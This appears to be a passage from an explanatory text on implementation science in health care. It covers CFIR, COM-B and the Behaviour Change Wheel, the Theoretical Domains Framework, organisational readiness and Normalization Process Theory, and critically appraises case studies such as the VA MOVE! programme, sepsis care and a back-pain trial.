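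Next, the team sets the boundaries between domains. It separates the innovation, which continues after the rollout, from the strategy used to introduce it, which stops. If a team blurs the two and the rollout fails, it cannot tell which was at fault. The team also decides where the inner setting ends and the outer setting begins. *4th IMPACT Webinar 2023* (Damschroder and Rogal, 2023) gives the example of a telephone coaching programme run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Veterans could have up to ten calls over six months from a central coaching centre. The local programme coordinator and the directors of primary care belonged to the inner setting, and the leaders of the national prevention office belonged to the outer setting.

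The researchers then choose which constructs to ask about, because a questionnaire covering all 48 would be too tiring. They keep those likely to help or hinder this innovation, or to differ between the sites. They also ask open questions, such as why the hospital is adopting the programme, to catch influences missing from the list.

Interviews should cover the people with power over the rollout, meaning decision-makers and the staff who deliver the innovation. Each interviewee can suggest others. Reardon's group advises against interviewing patients for this purpose unless they help to run the programme, since patients seldom have a say in whether a hospital adopts an innovation. Staff beliefs about patients' needs are still relevant, because they may affect how hard staff try.

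Analysts then code the transcripts by labelling each passage with the construct it concerns, adding new labels where none fits. Ideally two analysts do this separately and settle their differences by discussion. For each site, they gather everything the interviewees said about each construct into a memo and rate the construct from −2 (a strong barrier) to +2 (a strong facilitator). A faster method is to skip the transcripts and code notes as the interviews go along, but this loses some detail.

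*Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program* (Damschroder and Lowery, 2013) rates the influence of each construct from −2 to +2. A rating of +2 or −2 requires concrete examples from most interviewees, and from at least two. General remarks without examples get +1 or −1. A rating of 0 means that the influence is neutral, that good and bad effects cancel out, or that credible interviewees contradict each other. If nobody asked about a construct, its rating is missing.

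Finally, the researchers look for constructs whose ratings differ between the sites that succeeded and those that failed. Reardon and colleagues call these "difference-makers". A barrier that every site reports may be real, but it cannot explain why some sites succeeded and others didn't.

### Five hospitals and a weight programme

Damschroder and Lowery applied this method to MOVE!, a weight-management programme that the VA introduced across 155 medical centres and 872 clinics. In its first year, only about 8 of every 1,000 eligible veterans took part. In the second year, participation ranged from zero at many facilities to 37 per 1,000.

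The researchers picked three medical centres from the top quarter for participation and two from the bottom quarter, then changed the grouping after checking what each one offered. Site A had a high participation count for 2007, but its staff only assessed veterans and sent them to a community programme without following up, so the researchers classed it as a failure. Site C had failed at its first attempt and was partway through a second, so they put it in a separate category.

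Researchers interviewed 24 staff at the five sites by telephone between July and October 2007. Ten of the 31 constructs they assessed strongly distinguished the two successful sites from the two failing ones. The study used the 2009 version of CFIR, so some names differ from the current ones.

| Construct | A (low) | B (low) | C (in transition) | D (high) | E (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | −2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
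| Patient needs and resources | −2 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Networks and communications | −2 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Tension for change | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Relative priority | −1 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Goals and feedback | −2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Learning climate | missing | −1 | missing | +1 | +2 |
| Leadership engagement | −2 | −1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Planning | −1 | missing | +1 | +1 | +1 |
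| Reflecting and evaluating | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The ratings for relative advantage are based on how staff thought MOVE! compared with their other options. Site A's coordinator believed the community programme was getting similar results in half the time. Staff at site D valued that MOVE! brought psychologists and exercise specialists into work that dietitians had been doing alone. Site E already had a strong weight programme and welcomed the extra publicity.

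Site B shows why looking at one construct is not enough. Its staff thought reasonably well of MOVE!, and an energetic coordinator and a committed doctor supported it. But hospital managers were under orders to cut waiting lists, service chiefs would not release staff who had volunteered, and one coordinator learned only afterwards that the hospital had hired her replacement. At the successful sites, teams met regularly, tracked patients' weight and reported the results to senior staff.

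A rating can also describe something people can change. At site C, MOVE! was rated −2 for relative priority because clinics were struggling with a backlog of new patients. The programme's new coordinator turned this to her advantage. She argued for dedicated staff by showing managers that more than 100 referred patients were waiting three or four months for MOVE!, against a target of 30 days. Management later approved more staff time, according to *Manifestation of constructs that differentiated between high and low implementation facilities*, the supplement that sets out the interview evidence.

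A comparison this small is better at ruling out explanations than at proving them. If the ratings are right, a capable coordinator does not guarantee success, because site B had one and failed, and plentiful resources are not essential, because site E succeeded with a rating of −1 for available resources. But the study cannot show that the ten constructs matter elsewhere, or that other constructs do not matter. For example, four of the five sites found MOVE! easy to adapt, so adaptability could not distinguish the successful sites from the unsuccessful ones, even if the programme would have failed everywhere without it.

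Chance could also explain why some of the ten constructs separated the successes from the failures. With two successes and two failures, random ratings would put both successes above both failures on about one construct in six, or fewer when ratings tie. Over the 28 constructs with enough data, that could produce four or five apparent differences. Ten is clearly more than that, but the ten are not independent findings. The researchers often filed the same remark under leadership engagement, relative priority and available resources, so one supportive manager could raise several scores.

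The raters sometimes knew which sites had succeeded, as Damschroder and Lowery acknowledge, and this could have affected how they read the interviews. Labelling a difference as strong or weak also involved judgement. Tension for change counts as a strong difference although the two groups are only one point apart, while available resources counts as a weak one with an average gap of two points. The list of ten is also slightly inconsistent, because the paper's abstract names "executing" where its text and table have planning.

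### More sites, other methods

With more sites, researchers can calculate how closely ratings follow outcomes. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2016) evaluated the telephone coaching programme, which served 5,321 veterans at 24 medical facilities, in *Implementation evaluation of the Telephone Lifestyle Coaching (TLC) program*. They interviewed staff at some of the facilities, rated the constructs, and compared the ratings with how often staff referred patients for coaching. The User Guide gives the two strongest results. Success correlated with having an enthusiastic and capable programme leader at r = 0.65, and with effective efforts to engage primary care doctors and other staff at r = 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match (p = 0.03 for both).

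For an ordinary correlation, those figures imply about 11 facilities. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. A team that tests 30 constructs at the usual 5 per cent threshold should also expect one or two to reach significance by chance. The results justify a close look at programme leaders in the next study, but they are weak evidence of how much a better leader would achieve.

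Correlations treat each construct separately, though there may be several routes to success. Dodge, Youles and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Operational Partners Is Critical for Successful Implementation of Research Products*, allowed for this by using coincidence analysis, which searches for conditions, or combinations of conditions, whose presence always goes with the outcome. They surveyed the leaders of 32 VA research projects on access to care, each of which had produced a tool or treatment that clinics could use. According to the leaders, the VA had put the products of 11 projects fully into practice, those of 12 partly and those of nine not at all.

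Of 14 possible barriers and facilitators, the analysis found two that were each enough on their own: contact with the VA's national managers and commitment from local managers. Every project with at least one of them reached full or partial use, and together they accounted for 91 per cent of the successes.

The pattern is striking, but the survey took place after the projects had ended, and respondents were judging their own work. Managers may have made the projects succeed, or they may have taken an interest in projects that were already going well. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. Leaders whose product failed may also have remembered their managers as less helpful than they were.

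All three studies come from one American health system, and Damschroder, CFIR's lead developer, co-wrote each of them. Some constructs could not have mattered there. For example, none of the MOVE! sites felt any pressure from competitors. Damschroder and Lowery attributed this to the sites being public hospitals, so they warned against dropping the construct.

### What users and developers say is wrong with it

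The most common complaint about CFIR is that it is hard to use. In the developers' August 2020 survey, 58 per cent of respondents called it more complicated than necessary, a figure that combines the 16 per cent who answered "yes" with the 43 per cent who answered "partially". Combining the same answers to another question would show 95 per cent finding CFIR easy for implementation researchers to use. Only 16 per cent answered "yes" when asked whether other people would find it easy, which matters more if hospital managers are supposed to diagnose their own problems.

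One respondent said that five years of using CFIR had only made it harder to interpret. Another thought that people blamed the framework for the difficulty of implementation itself. Damschroder and colleagues noted that users who found the list too long also kept finding gaps in it. More respondents recommended adding constructs than removing them, and the revised list grew. The developers say nobody should use all of it. This is sensible, though choosing the right subset takes some prior idea of what is going wrong, and the User Guide recommends having an experienced analyst on the team. The survey reached only researchers who had published work with CFIR, so it left out anyone who tried it and gave up.

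Many studies also apply CFIR too late to help the rollout they examine. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) examined 26 articles that made meaningful use of CFIR, 15 of which had used it after implementation. By then interviewees know the outcome, and a list of barriers can benefit only the next site. Teams can instead use the framework to interview staff before a launch, and its developers say it can help teams choose strategies that address the barriers they find. But only a third of the survey's respondents had used it to design a strategy, while more than four-fifths had used it to collect, analyse or interpret data.

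Some users asked whether the ratings describe the organisation or people's opinions of it. The developers accept that the answers mix the two. A researcher can confirm that a hospital has electronic records, but whether they help staff with their work is partly a matter of judgement. For some constructs, the opinion is what matters. Site E's staff saw MOVE! as an extension of their own programme, although a national office had designed it. The researchers recorded it as home-grown because staff would act on what they believed. Opinions are a poorer guide to money or staffing, which a researcher could check against budgets and rotas. Surveys would cost less than interviews, but Reardon and colleagues say that researchers have yet to validate most CFIR questionnaires widely.

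The developers also say that CFIR suits projects with a defined inner setting, such as a hospital, school or city, and an implementation outcome to predict or explain. It does not explain why a treatment helps one patient more than another, or show how to design an innovation. Its implementation process domain covers how well people planned and engaged others, but does not prescribe the steps they should take. For those, Reardon and colleagues tell teams to pair CFIR with a process model.

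## What makes individual professionals change their behaviour?

Two nurses on the same ward, with the same manager and the same dispensers, may clean their hands at very different rates. CFIR handles such differences with constructs borrowed from COM-B, which stands for capability, opportunity, motivation and behaviour. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) proposed COM-B in *The behaviour change wheel* as a general model of what must be in place for a person to do something.

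Michie and colleagues began with motivation and asked what else a person needs in order to act. A 1991 meeting of American behavioural theorists had settled on skill, a strong intention and no obstacle that makes the act impossible. In US criminal law, prosecutors have to show means, opportunity and motive. Michie and colleagues took some confidence from finding nearly the same list in such different traditions. They then widened motivation to include habit and emotion, which popular theories in health psychology tended to leave out. Each component has two subtypes.

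| Component | Subtype | What it covers | How it could be lacking on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Physical | Bodily ability and skill | A nurse with an injured wrist cannot rub both hands properly |
| | Psychological | Knowledge, understanding and reasoning | A new nurse does not know that bed rails carry germs |
| Opportunity | Physical | What the surroundings allow, including time | The dispenser is by the door, far from the beds |
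| | Social | What the surrounding culture makes thinkable or normal | Nobody else on the round stops to do it |
| Motivation | Reflective | Conscious judgements and plans | A surgeon believes that gloves are enough |
| | Automatic | Emotions, impulses and habits | A doctor hurrying to an alarm does not reach for the rub |

Michie and colleagues hold that a behaviour needs all of these except reflective motivation. The components also affect one another. Moving the dispenser to the bedside improves opportunity, and it may also build a habit, so that the nurse cleans her hands without thinking.

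### From a diagnosis to a remedy

COM-B is the hub of the Behaviour Change Wheel, which links a diagnosis to possible remedies. Michie and colleagues reviewed 19 existing frameworks for classifying interventions and extracted nine "intervention functions", the ways an intervention can change behaviour. None of the 19 frameworks covered all nine.

| Function | How it works | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|
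| Education | Adds knowledge or understanding | A talk on how infections spread |
| Persuasion | Uses communication to stir feelings or prompt action | A patient describes catching an infection |
| Incentivisation | Creates an expectation of reward | A prize for the best ward |
| Coercion | Creates an expectation of punishment or cost | A warning after repeated lapses |
| Training | Imparts skills | Practice under supervision |
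| Restriction | Uses rules to reduce the opportunity for a behaviour or its rivals | A ban on wristwatches |
| Environmental restructuring | Changes the physical or social surroundings | A dispenser at every bed |
| Modelling | Gives people an example to imitate | The consultant cleans her hands first |
| Enablement | Removes other barriers to capability or opportunity | A gentler rub for staff with cracked skin |

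The outer ring holds seven kinds of policy that can support these functions: communication and marketing, guidelines, taxes and other fiscal measures, regulation, legislation, environmental or social planning, and service provision. A designer works from the hub outwards. If staff lack physical opportunity, the Wheel's options are restriction, environmental restructuring and enablement. Guidelines can support all three, so a health authority might issue one that requires a dispenser at every bed. If reflective motivation is the problem, the options are education, persuasion, incentivisation and coercion.

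Michie and colleagues illustrate the method with family doctors who rarely advise smokers to quit. One study had found that worry about harming the relationship with the patient alone accounted for a significant part of the variation in how often doctors gave this advice. A designer using that result would try to reduce the worry. Using COM-B, Michie and colleagues also noticed that doctors were short of time, had nothing to prompt them and got no emotional reward for giving the advice. If every doctor is short of time, that shortage would not appear among the "difference-makers" sought in CFIR studies, but it may still make all of them less likely to give the advice.

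To check whether people could apply the Wheel consistently, Michie and West separately classified the 24 parts of England's 2010 tobacco strategy. They agreed on 88 per cent of their codes, and on 79 per cent for national guidance on obesity. Two tobacco policy experts then coded the tobacco strategy, and their codes matched the agreed version 85 and 75 per cent of the time. Consistent coding is useful, but it doesn't show that the Wheel leads to better interventions.

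### Fourteen domains

"Motivation" is too broad a category to guide an interview. The Theoretical Domains Framework divides the influences on behaviour more finely. *Validation of the theoretical domains framework for use in behaviour change* (Cane, O'Connor and Michie, 2012) describes how it was developed. In 2005 a group of 18 psychological theorists, working with health service researchers and health psychologists, collected 33 theories of behaviour change and the 128 constructs in them. They grouped the constructs into 12 domains and wrote sample interview questions for each, so that people without a psychology degree could use the theories.

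Cane and colleagues tested that grouping on 37 specialists who did not know the framework. Eighteen of them placed 112 constructs under the 12 domain names. The other 19 sorted the constructs into their own groups and named them. Based on the results, Cane and colleagues dropped one domain and split others, which left 14 domains containing 84 constructs. Three experts then independently matched the domains to COM-B and agreed completely.

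| COM-B component | Domains |
|---|---|
| Psychological capability | Knowledge; skills; memory, attention and decision processes; behavioural regulation (such as monitoring oneself and breaking habits) |
| Physical capability | Skills |
| Social opportunity | Social influences |
| Physical opportunity | Environmental context and resources |
| Reflective motivation | Social or professional role and identity; beliefs about capabilities; optimism; beliefs about consequences; intentions; goals |
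| Automatic motivation | Social or professional role and identity; optimism; reinforcement (rewards and punishments); emotion |

Cane and colleagues report "good support" for this structure, which overstates the evidence. They measured how clearly the freely sorted groups stood apart with a score from −1 to 1. By the benchmarks they cite, a score above 0.70 indicates a strong structure and one below 0.25 indicates hardly any. Their best solution scored 0.29. Knowledge did not form a group at all, and they kept it because the specialists who were given the label used it confidently. The exercise also shows only which ideas psychologists group together, not whether the 14 domains are the main influences on what a nurse does. The framework can still be useful as a checklist for interviews, even if the boundaries between its domains are blurred.

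### Sepsis care in a London hospital

Sepsis is a complication of infection that can lead to shock and organ failure. British hospitals treat it with the "Sepsis Six", in which staff measure the patient's blood lactate and urine output, take blood cultures, and give antibiotics, oxygen and intravenous fluids within an hour. A national audit found median delivery rates of 27 to 47 per cent, according to *Characterising an implementation intervention in terms of behaviour change techniques and theory* (Steinmo, Fuller and colleagues, 2015). At one London hospital, a specialist nursing team had spent four years refining its own programme to improve delivery through small trials on the wards. According to the hospital's unpublished figures, delivery had risen from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, short of the 95 per cent target. *Bridging the gap between pragmatic intervention design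 and theory* (Steinmo, Michie and colleagues, 2016) used the Theoretical Domains Framework to look for what the programme was missing.

This kind of analysis starts by specifying the behaviour. French, Green and colleagues (2012), in *Developing theory-informed behaviour change interventions to implement evidence into practice*, ask "Who needs to do what, differently?" and add when and where. For sepsis, doctors and nurses in six clinical areas needed to carry out all six steps, timed from when a patient had a source of infection and two warning signs, such as a fast heart rate. "Improve sepsis care" would have been too vague a goal to analyse, because a nurse's reasons for not calling a doctor differ from a doctor's reasons for not prescribing fluids.

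Steinmo's team then interviewed 34 staff, 17 individually and the rest in three focus groups. They asked each person to recall a patient who had not received all six steps in time, and say what had got in the way and what would have helped, with prompts for all 14 domains. Two researchers then assigned the answers to domains. Every domain except optimism came up, and the team found 21 themes.

The team kept five themes that it judged the hospital could realistically act on, covering seven domains. Staff feared harming patients with too much fluid, which is a belief about consequences. Junior nurses found it hard to challenge a doctor who held back treatment, which the team classed under domains including social influences and beliefs about capabilities. There were too few doctors at night, which is a matter of environment and resources. The domain of memory, attention and decisions was among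 the five that staff raised most often, but none of the chosen themes covers it.

The last step was to choose techniques to suit the domains. Psychologists have compiled a taxonomy of 93 behaviour change techniques, the smallest parts of an intervention that could change behaviour by themselves. Examples are a written commitment, feedback on results or an object placed where people will see it. Published guides suggest which techniques suit which domain. Using the taxonomy and these guides, the nursing team and researchers proposed 26 changes to the programme. Four nurses judged whether each proposal was affordable, practicable, effective, acceptable, safe and fair. Each yes earned one point, for a maximum of 24, and the nurses then discussed the results.

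The revised training addressed staff's fear of giving fluids with evidence about the benefits and harms. Senior clinicians would sign an agreement that committed their whole ward to the Sepsis Six and encouraged staff to challenge one another. The team also designed training for the night co-ordinator, who responds to emergencies when no doctor is on site. Six of the techniques were new to the hospital's programme.

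Steinmo and colleagues could not test whether the new version worked better, because the hospital postponed introducing it on more wards. Their case shows that busy clinicians can carry out such an analysis with help from behavioural scientists, but not whether they could do it alone or whether patients benefited.

### A trial on back pain

The IMPLEMENT trial tested an intervention designed with these tools. Australian guidelines tell general practitioners (GPs) to order x-rays for new back pain only if they suspect a fracture, and to advise patients to stay active. More than a quarter of patients were getting x-rays anyway. French's team held focus groups with 42 GPs, sorted the barriers by domain and matched each to techniques. Some GPs, for example, said they lacked the communication skills to reassure a patient without an x-ray. The team classed this under skills and beliefs about capabilities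 and matched it to rehearsal, so GPs practised on trained mock patients who kept demanding an x-ray.

*Evaluation of a Theory-Informed Implementation Intervention* (French, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) reports a cluster randomised trial, which assigned whole general practices to one of two groups. The team invited all 1,688 practices in the state of Victoria, and 92 took part. They offered the 59 GPs in 45 practices two three-hour workshops and a DVD. The 53 GPs in the other 47 practices got only the guideline.

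French and colleagues needed about 2,300 patients in their trial to measure x-ray referrals and disability, but recruited 29, partly because busy GPs forgot to ask them. Instead, they asked the GPs questions about four imaginary patients and obtained from Medicare, the public insurer, the number of back scans each GP had ordered over 12 months.

| Measure | Workshops | Guideline only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
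|---|---|---|---|
| Would not x-ray the imaginary patient | 83% | 68% | 1.76 (1.01 to 3.05) |
| Would advise normal activity | 80% | 51% | 4.49 (1.90 to 10.60) |
| Back x-rays ordered per 1,000 patients | 8.3 | 10.2 | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |
| Back CT scans ordered per 1,000 patients | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.92 (0.66 to 1.27) |

The first two rows give odds ratios and the others give rate ratios, all adjusted for differences between the groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The workshops clearly changed what GPs said they would do, but it is uncertain whether they changed what GPs did. The x-ray result is compatible with anything from a 39 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The insurer's records also included patients with chronic pain or fractures, which may have hidden some of the effect. The imaginary cases may have exaggerated it, because they tested GPs on exactly what the workshops had taught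 and people tend to give the answer they think is expected.

Other results suggest why the effect might be small. Only 36 of the 59 GPs attended both workshops. GPs in both groups also began with strong intentions to follow the guideline, averaging about 5.5 out of 7 for managing without x-rays and 6 for advising activity, which left little room for persuasion to strengthen them.

Even if the workshops had clearly succeeded, the study would not have shown that the theory helped, because it compared them with a printed guideline. To test the design method, researchers would have to compare these workshops with equally long ones that experienced teachers had planned without that method. French and colleagues acknowledge that reviews disagree on whether interventions designed with theory do better, and they call for comparisons with other ways of designing them.

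Later evidence doesn't settle the matter either. *General practice chlamydia testing*, a study of British GP staff, cites a randomised trial in which education designed with the Wheel increased alcohol screening in primary care, but only compared with a waiting list. *Use of the Capability, Opportunity and Motivation Behaviour model (COM-B)*, an overview of reviews on physical activity after stroke, found that 3 of 12 interventions addressing one component of the model were effective, compared with 14 of 17 addressing two. This fits the idea that people need several things at once, but the interventions that addressed two may also have been longer or better funded, and they targeted patients' behaviour rather than professionals'. *Application of the behavior change wheel in supporting self-management*, a review of ten studies of bowel cancer screening and self-care, found improvements, but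 the studies varied too much to pool their results.

### Can COM-B be wrong?

One objection to COM-B is that no observation could count against it. Michie and colleagues define motivation as all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour, and opportunity as everything outside the person that makes a behaviour possible or prompts it. Together with capability, these cover nearly everything that could cause an action. *Understanding hand hygiene behaviour in the intensive care unit to inform interventions* reports interviews with 26 staff, conducted using COM-B. The vast majority said they had the knowledge and skills, and they were motivated to clean their hands. If such staff still sometimes fail to clean their hands, a supporter of COM-B can always reply that they must have lacked habit or opportunity and that the interviews missed this.

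Michie and colleagues anticipated a related complaint, that behaviour is too complex and the terms too loose for a scientific framework. They answered that this was an empirical question, and that giving up would leave the field to "opinion and fashion". They proposed testing whether the Wheel helps people choose suitable interventions more efficiently. That is a fair test, and the Wheel could fail it, but IMPLEMENT was not designed to carry it out. Particular diagnoses can fail too. If a hospital blames missed hand washing on distant dispensers, moves them and sees no change, it has probably misjudged the cause. Such a failure does not refute COM-B, so COM-B is better treated as a way of organising the search for causes than as a theory that predicts them.

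The other objection is that the approach turns an organisation's failings into an individual's. Michie and colleagues reply that COM-B gives no priority to the individual, and that its opportunity component is the context. This is true of COM-B, but only two of the 14 domains in the Theoretical Domains Framework belong to opportunity, while eight belong to motivation. An interviewer who gave every domain equal time would spend a seventh of the interview on opportunity. Cane and colleagues also put leadership and organisational commitment under professional role and identity, which counts as motivation.

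The remedies also tend to target individuals rather than their working conditions. GPs in the back pain study said they had too little time to explain why an x-ray was unnecessary. The designers gave them handouts and showed them how to fit the explanation into a normal appointment, but did not make appointments longer. In London, the team responded to a shortage of doctors at night by training the night co-ordinator. Both teams had correctly recorded the barrier as environmental, but a workshop or a ward programme cannot change staffing. A hospital that suspects its rotas or budgets are the barrier would do better to use CFIR's inner setting as well, and to interview the managers who control them.

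## How do teams become ready for a new practice and make it routine?

A nurse can start cleaning her hands without waiting for her colleagues, but a doctor who checks an electronic patient record for allergies depends on somebody else having entered them. When many people must change together, it also matters whether they expect one another to do their part, which COM-B does not treat as a separate factor. Bryan Weiner's theory of organisational readiness covers the time before such a change begins, and Normalization Process Theory covers the work of making the new practice routine.

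### Willing and able, together

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) defines organisational readiness as a state of mind that the members of an organisation share. It combines change commitment, the shared resolve to carry out a particular change, with change efficacy, the shared belief that together they can do it. Members can have either one without the other. For example, a hospital's staff may badly want a new records system but doubt that they could introduce it.

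Commitment depends mainly on how much people value the change, which Weiner calls change valence. A nurse may want electronic records because she cannot read the doctors' handwriting, and a manager may want them because an inspector is coming. Weiner suspects that such a mixture of reasons may work as well as a shared one. But he distinguishes people who want a change from those who feel they ought to support it and those who have no choice. In research he cites, employees who wanted a change cooperated more and did more to win over others.

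Efficacy depends on whether staff believe they know what the change will take, have the people, money and equipment for it, and can do it now, given the timing and local politics. Weiner classes budgets and staffing as capacity, not readiness, though staff take them into account when they judge their chances. Two hospitals with the same resources can therefore differ in readiness.

Readiness is also specific to each change. Even a hospital with a good record of innovation may be ready for electronic records but not for same-day appointments. A manager can try to raise readiness by working on either part of it, and Weiner doubts that any one method is best. Creating a sense of urgency may help where staff are complacent but not where they are already uncertain.

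Weiner predicts that people in a ready organisation will start sooner, try harder, persist through setbacks and do more than their jobs require. In his example, a community health centre introduces a register of its diabetic patients. If readiness is low, staff resist the register, give up more easily and use it inconsistently. High readiness does not guarantee better care, because the register may be badly designed or staff may misjudge what they can do.

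### Turning individual answers into one score

Researchers can only measure a shared state by questioning individuals. *Organizational readiness for implementing change* (Shea, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014), which Weiner co-wrote, tests ORIC, a questionnaire based on his theory. Staff rate ten statements, five on commitment and five on efficacy, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The statements are about "people who work here", not the respondent. Shea and colleagues started with twelve statements but dropped two on efficacy because respondents treated them as statements about motivation.

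To produce a score for an organisation, researchers first average each person's answers on each scale. They then check whether colleagues agree, and only if they do is it legitimate to average across people. Suppose that everyone on one ward answers 3, while on another half the staff answer 1 and half answer 5. Both wards average 3, but on the second ward that number describes nobody. A common index of agreement, in its simplest form, is:

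agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ 2)

Variance measures how widely answers spread, and it would be 2 if staff picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random. The first ward scores 1, which is perfect agreement. The second has a variance of 4 and scores −1, so it has no shared level of readiness, and Weiner would treat the staff's disagreement as a warning.

Shea and colleagues tested the ORIC questionnaire on students, who rated fictional hospitals, and then on 311 staff of international aid organisations that were planning to use mobile technology. Ten organisations had enough respondents to analyse, and in eight of them staff agreed closely enough to justify averaging their answers. But differences between organisations explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in answers about commitment and 2 per cent in answers about efficacy, and the 2 per cent could easily be due to chance. If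 every organisation gets much the same efficacy score, the score cannot help predict which ones will succeed.

Some ORIC users skip the check for agreement. *Organizational Factors Moderating Changes in Tobacco Use Dependence Care Delivery*, a study of addiction treatment centres, collected ORIC answers from each centre's leadership. Shea's group had advised against relying on a single respondent, such as a chief executive, because researchers cannot tell from one person's answer whether others share the view.

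Researchers in the VA health system developed the Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment (ORCA) to judge a site's chances before a new clinical practice begins. *Predicting implementation from organizational readiness for change* (Helfrich, Blevins and colleagues, 2011) describes its 77 items, which are grouped into 19 subscales and then into three main scales covering the evidence for the practice, the organisational context, and facilitation, meaning the support available for making the change. An opening statement names the practice and what it should achieve. Researchers average the items in each subscale, then the subscales in each scale, and then the scores of everyone at the facility. Averaging by subscale prevents a topic with nine questions from counting three times as much as a topic with three.

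ORCA measures much that Weiner would call a cause of readiness, such as leadership and evidence. This makes it a less exact measure of readiness as he defines it, but it may be more useful to a manager, because a low score on one scale suggests what to work on.

Helfrich and colleagues also worried about the halo effect, in which people judge particular qualities by their general impression. Staff who like their jobs, for example, may rate everything about the hospital highly. To detect this, they planned to compare ORCA scores with job satisfaction. Readiness should correlate with satisfaction with managers, but hardly at all with satisfaction with pay, because national pay tables largely determine what VA staff earn. If readiness correlated equally with both, the scores would probably reflect general mood.

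### Does readiness predict success?

Early studies reported strong links between readiness and success. Helfrich and colleagues note that in one of them, readiness explained 47 per cent of the variation in how well cardiac surgery programmes had made short-term improvements. But the researchers asked about readiness and success at the same time, after the event, so faulty memory could have distorted the answers, as in the survey of VA project leaders.

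Mettert, Dorsey and colleagues (2017), in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* of an implementation research society, reported that few measures in the field had been shown to predict anything. According to *Unpacking organizational readiness for change* (2020), a systematic review, the available readiness questionnaires concentrate on conditions inside the organisation and the characteristics of individuals, and their items are so specific that users need to tailor them. Tailoring makes a questionnaire more relevant to one hospital but makes its scores harder to compare with another's.

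Researchers also disagree about what readiness is. Weiner, Dorsey and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the Fifth Biennial Conference*, reviewed readiness measures under CFIR's older headings of leadership engagement, available resources, and access to knowledge, but Weiner's own theory does not count resources as part of readiness. A finding that "readiness" predicts success may therefore refer to staff's state of mind in one study and to their budget in another.

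The best-known positive finding comes from MOVE!, the VA weight programme that Damschroder and Lowery also studied. In *Implementing the MOVE! Weight-Management Program in the Veterans Health Administration, 2007-2010*, Weiner, Haynes-Maslow and colleagues (2011) interviewed 68 people at ten facilities and rated six organisational factors at each as favourable, mixed or unfavourable. Readiness and having a champion, someone who argues for the programme, were each favourable at seven facilities, mixed at two and unfavourable at one. No other factor was favourable at more than three.

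But all ten facilities introduced MOVE!, including the one rated unready, so the study had no failures to compare them with. It can show at most that readiness was common among facilities that went ahead. Only 14 of the 126 invited facilities agreed to take part, and those interested in the programme may have been more likely to accept. The interviews began after the programme did, and the ratings relied on whether a site had run weight programmes before and whether it expected to be held to account, not on a survey of shared commitment. The study's activity figures for 2006 are inconclusive, because the unready facility had the fewest MOVE! visits (358) but one ready facility had only 409.

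According to the interviews, senior managers at four facilities said they supported MOVE! but did not pay for it until the VA began holding them accountable for screening patients for obesity. The delay before then gave sites time to prepare, but at two of them it also removed the urgency and slowed the work.

Newer studies have measured readiness at the start. Livet, Blanchard and Richard (2022), in *Readiness as a precursor of early implementation outcomes*, worked with seven specialty clinics to build readiness and tracked acceptability, appropriateness, feasibility and intention to adopt. *A multi-site study of implementing a school-based health promotion intervention in Sweden* found that readiness correlated strongly with acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility before the programme started. Both studies compare opinions with other opinions, so a halo effect, in which a generally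 favourable view raises every rating, could explain a link between them.

*Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation* (Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues, 2026) compared readiness with behaviour at ten Swedish labour wards that adopted a digital version of the World Health Organization's Labour Care Guide, in which staff record the progress of a birth. Shortly before the wards adopted it, 282 of 904 staff answered E-Ready 2.0, a questionnaire for digital health tools. The researchers then examined 750 births over nine months to see how fully staff had completed the sections that were new to Swedish practice, which cover support for the woman and shared decisions. Median completion was 81.6 per cent for the three least ready wards, 83.5 for the middle four and 85.1 for the three most ready.

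The order matches Weiner's theory, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. Giving each respondent their ward's average score reproduces the published medians exactly. That method treats 282 people as separate tests of the theory when there were only ten wards. Ranking the ten wards on both measures gives a correlation of about 0.5, and chance would produce one that strong about one time in eight. The ward with the second-highest readiness completed less of the new sections than the ward with the lowest. Smaller wards also had higher readiness and fuller records, so ward size could explain some of the link.

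A low or divided score is therefore a good reason to talk to staff before a launch, but the scores are not yet good enough predictors for choosing which hospitals should go ahead.

### The work of making a practice routine

Normalization Process Theory is about what people do after a practice is introduced. Carl May, Tracy Finch and colleagues developed it from an earlier model of how complex treatments become part of everyday care, and published it in 2009. A practice is "normalised" when it has become an ordinary part of the job. *Development of a theory of implementation and integration* describes four kinds of work that produce this result, each of which people must collectively invest in.

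| Construct | Question for the team | What people invest |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do we agree what this is for, and how it differs from what we do now? | Meaning |
| Cognitive participation | Who needs to take part, and are they committed? | Commitment |
| Collective action | Can we do the work together with the time, skills and tools we have? | Effort |
| Reflexive monitoring | How is it going, and what should we change? | Understanding |

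The NoMAD questionnaire is a survey based on these constructs. *Using the Normalization Process Theory to qualitatively explore sense-making*, a study of a programme to speed recovery after surgery, describes it as a 23-item instrument. Three items cover how familiar the practice feels and whether it is, or will become, a normal part of the respondent's work. The other 20 measure how far staff agree with statements about the four constructs. A team can repeat the survey to see which kind of work is falling behind.

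May and colleagues published a coding manual in 2022 that gives analysts common definitions for labelling interview transcripts. The theory now separates the contexts in which people introduce a practice, the mechanisms through which they establish it (the four constructs), and the outcomes. *Finding meaning*, a study of screening patients for social risks, uses this arrangement and adds that a practice becomes routine only if people deal with all four constructs.

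### A digital birth record, seen through the theory

Sjöberg's team did not use Normalization Process Theory, but their figures show what each construct would lead a team to look for.

Coherence seems to have been good. About 80 per cent of the staff who answered saw value in the Labour Care Guide, and 86 per cent said the goals for introducing it were clear. But only 56 per cent said their managers had explained why the ward needed it.

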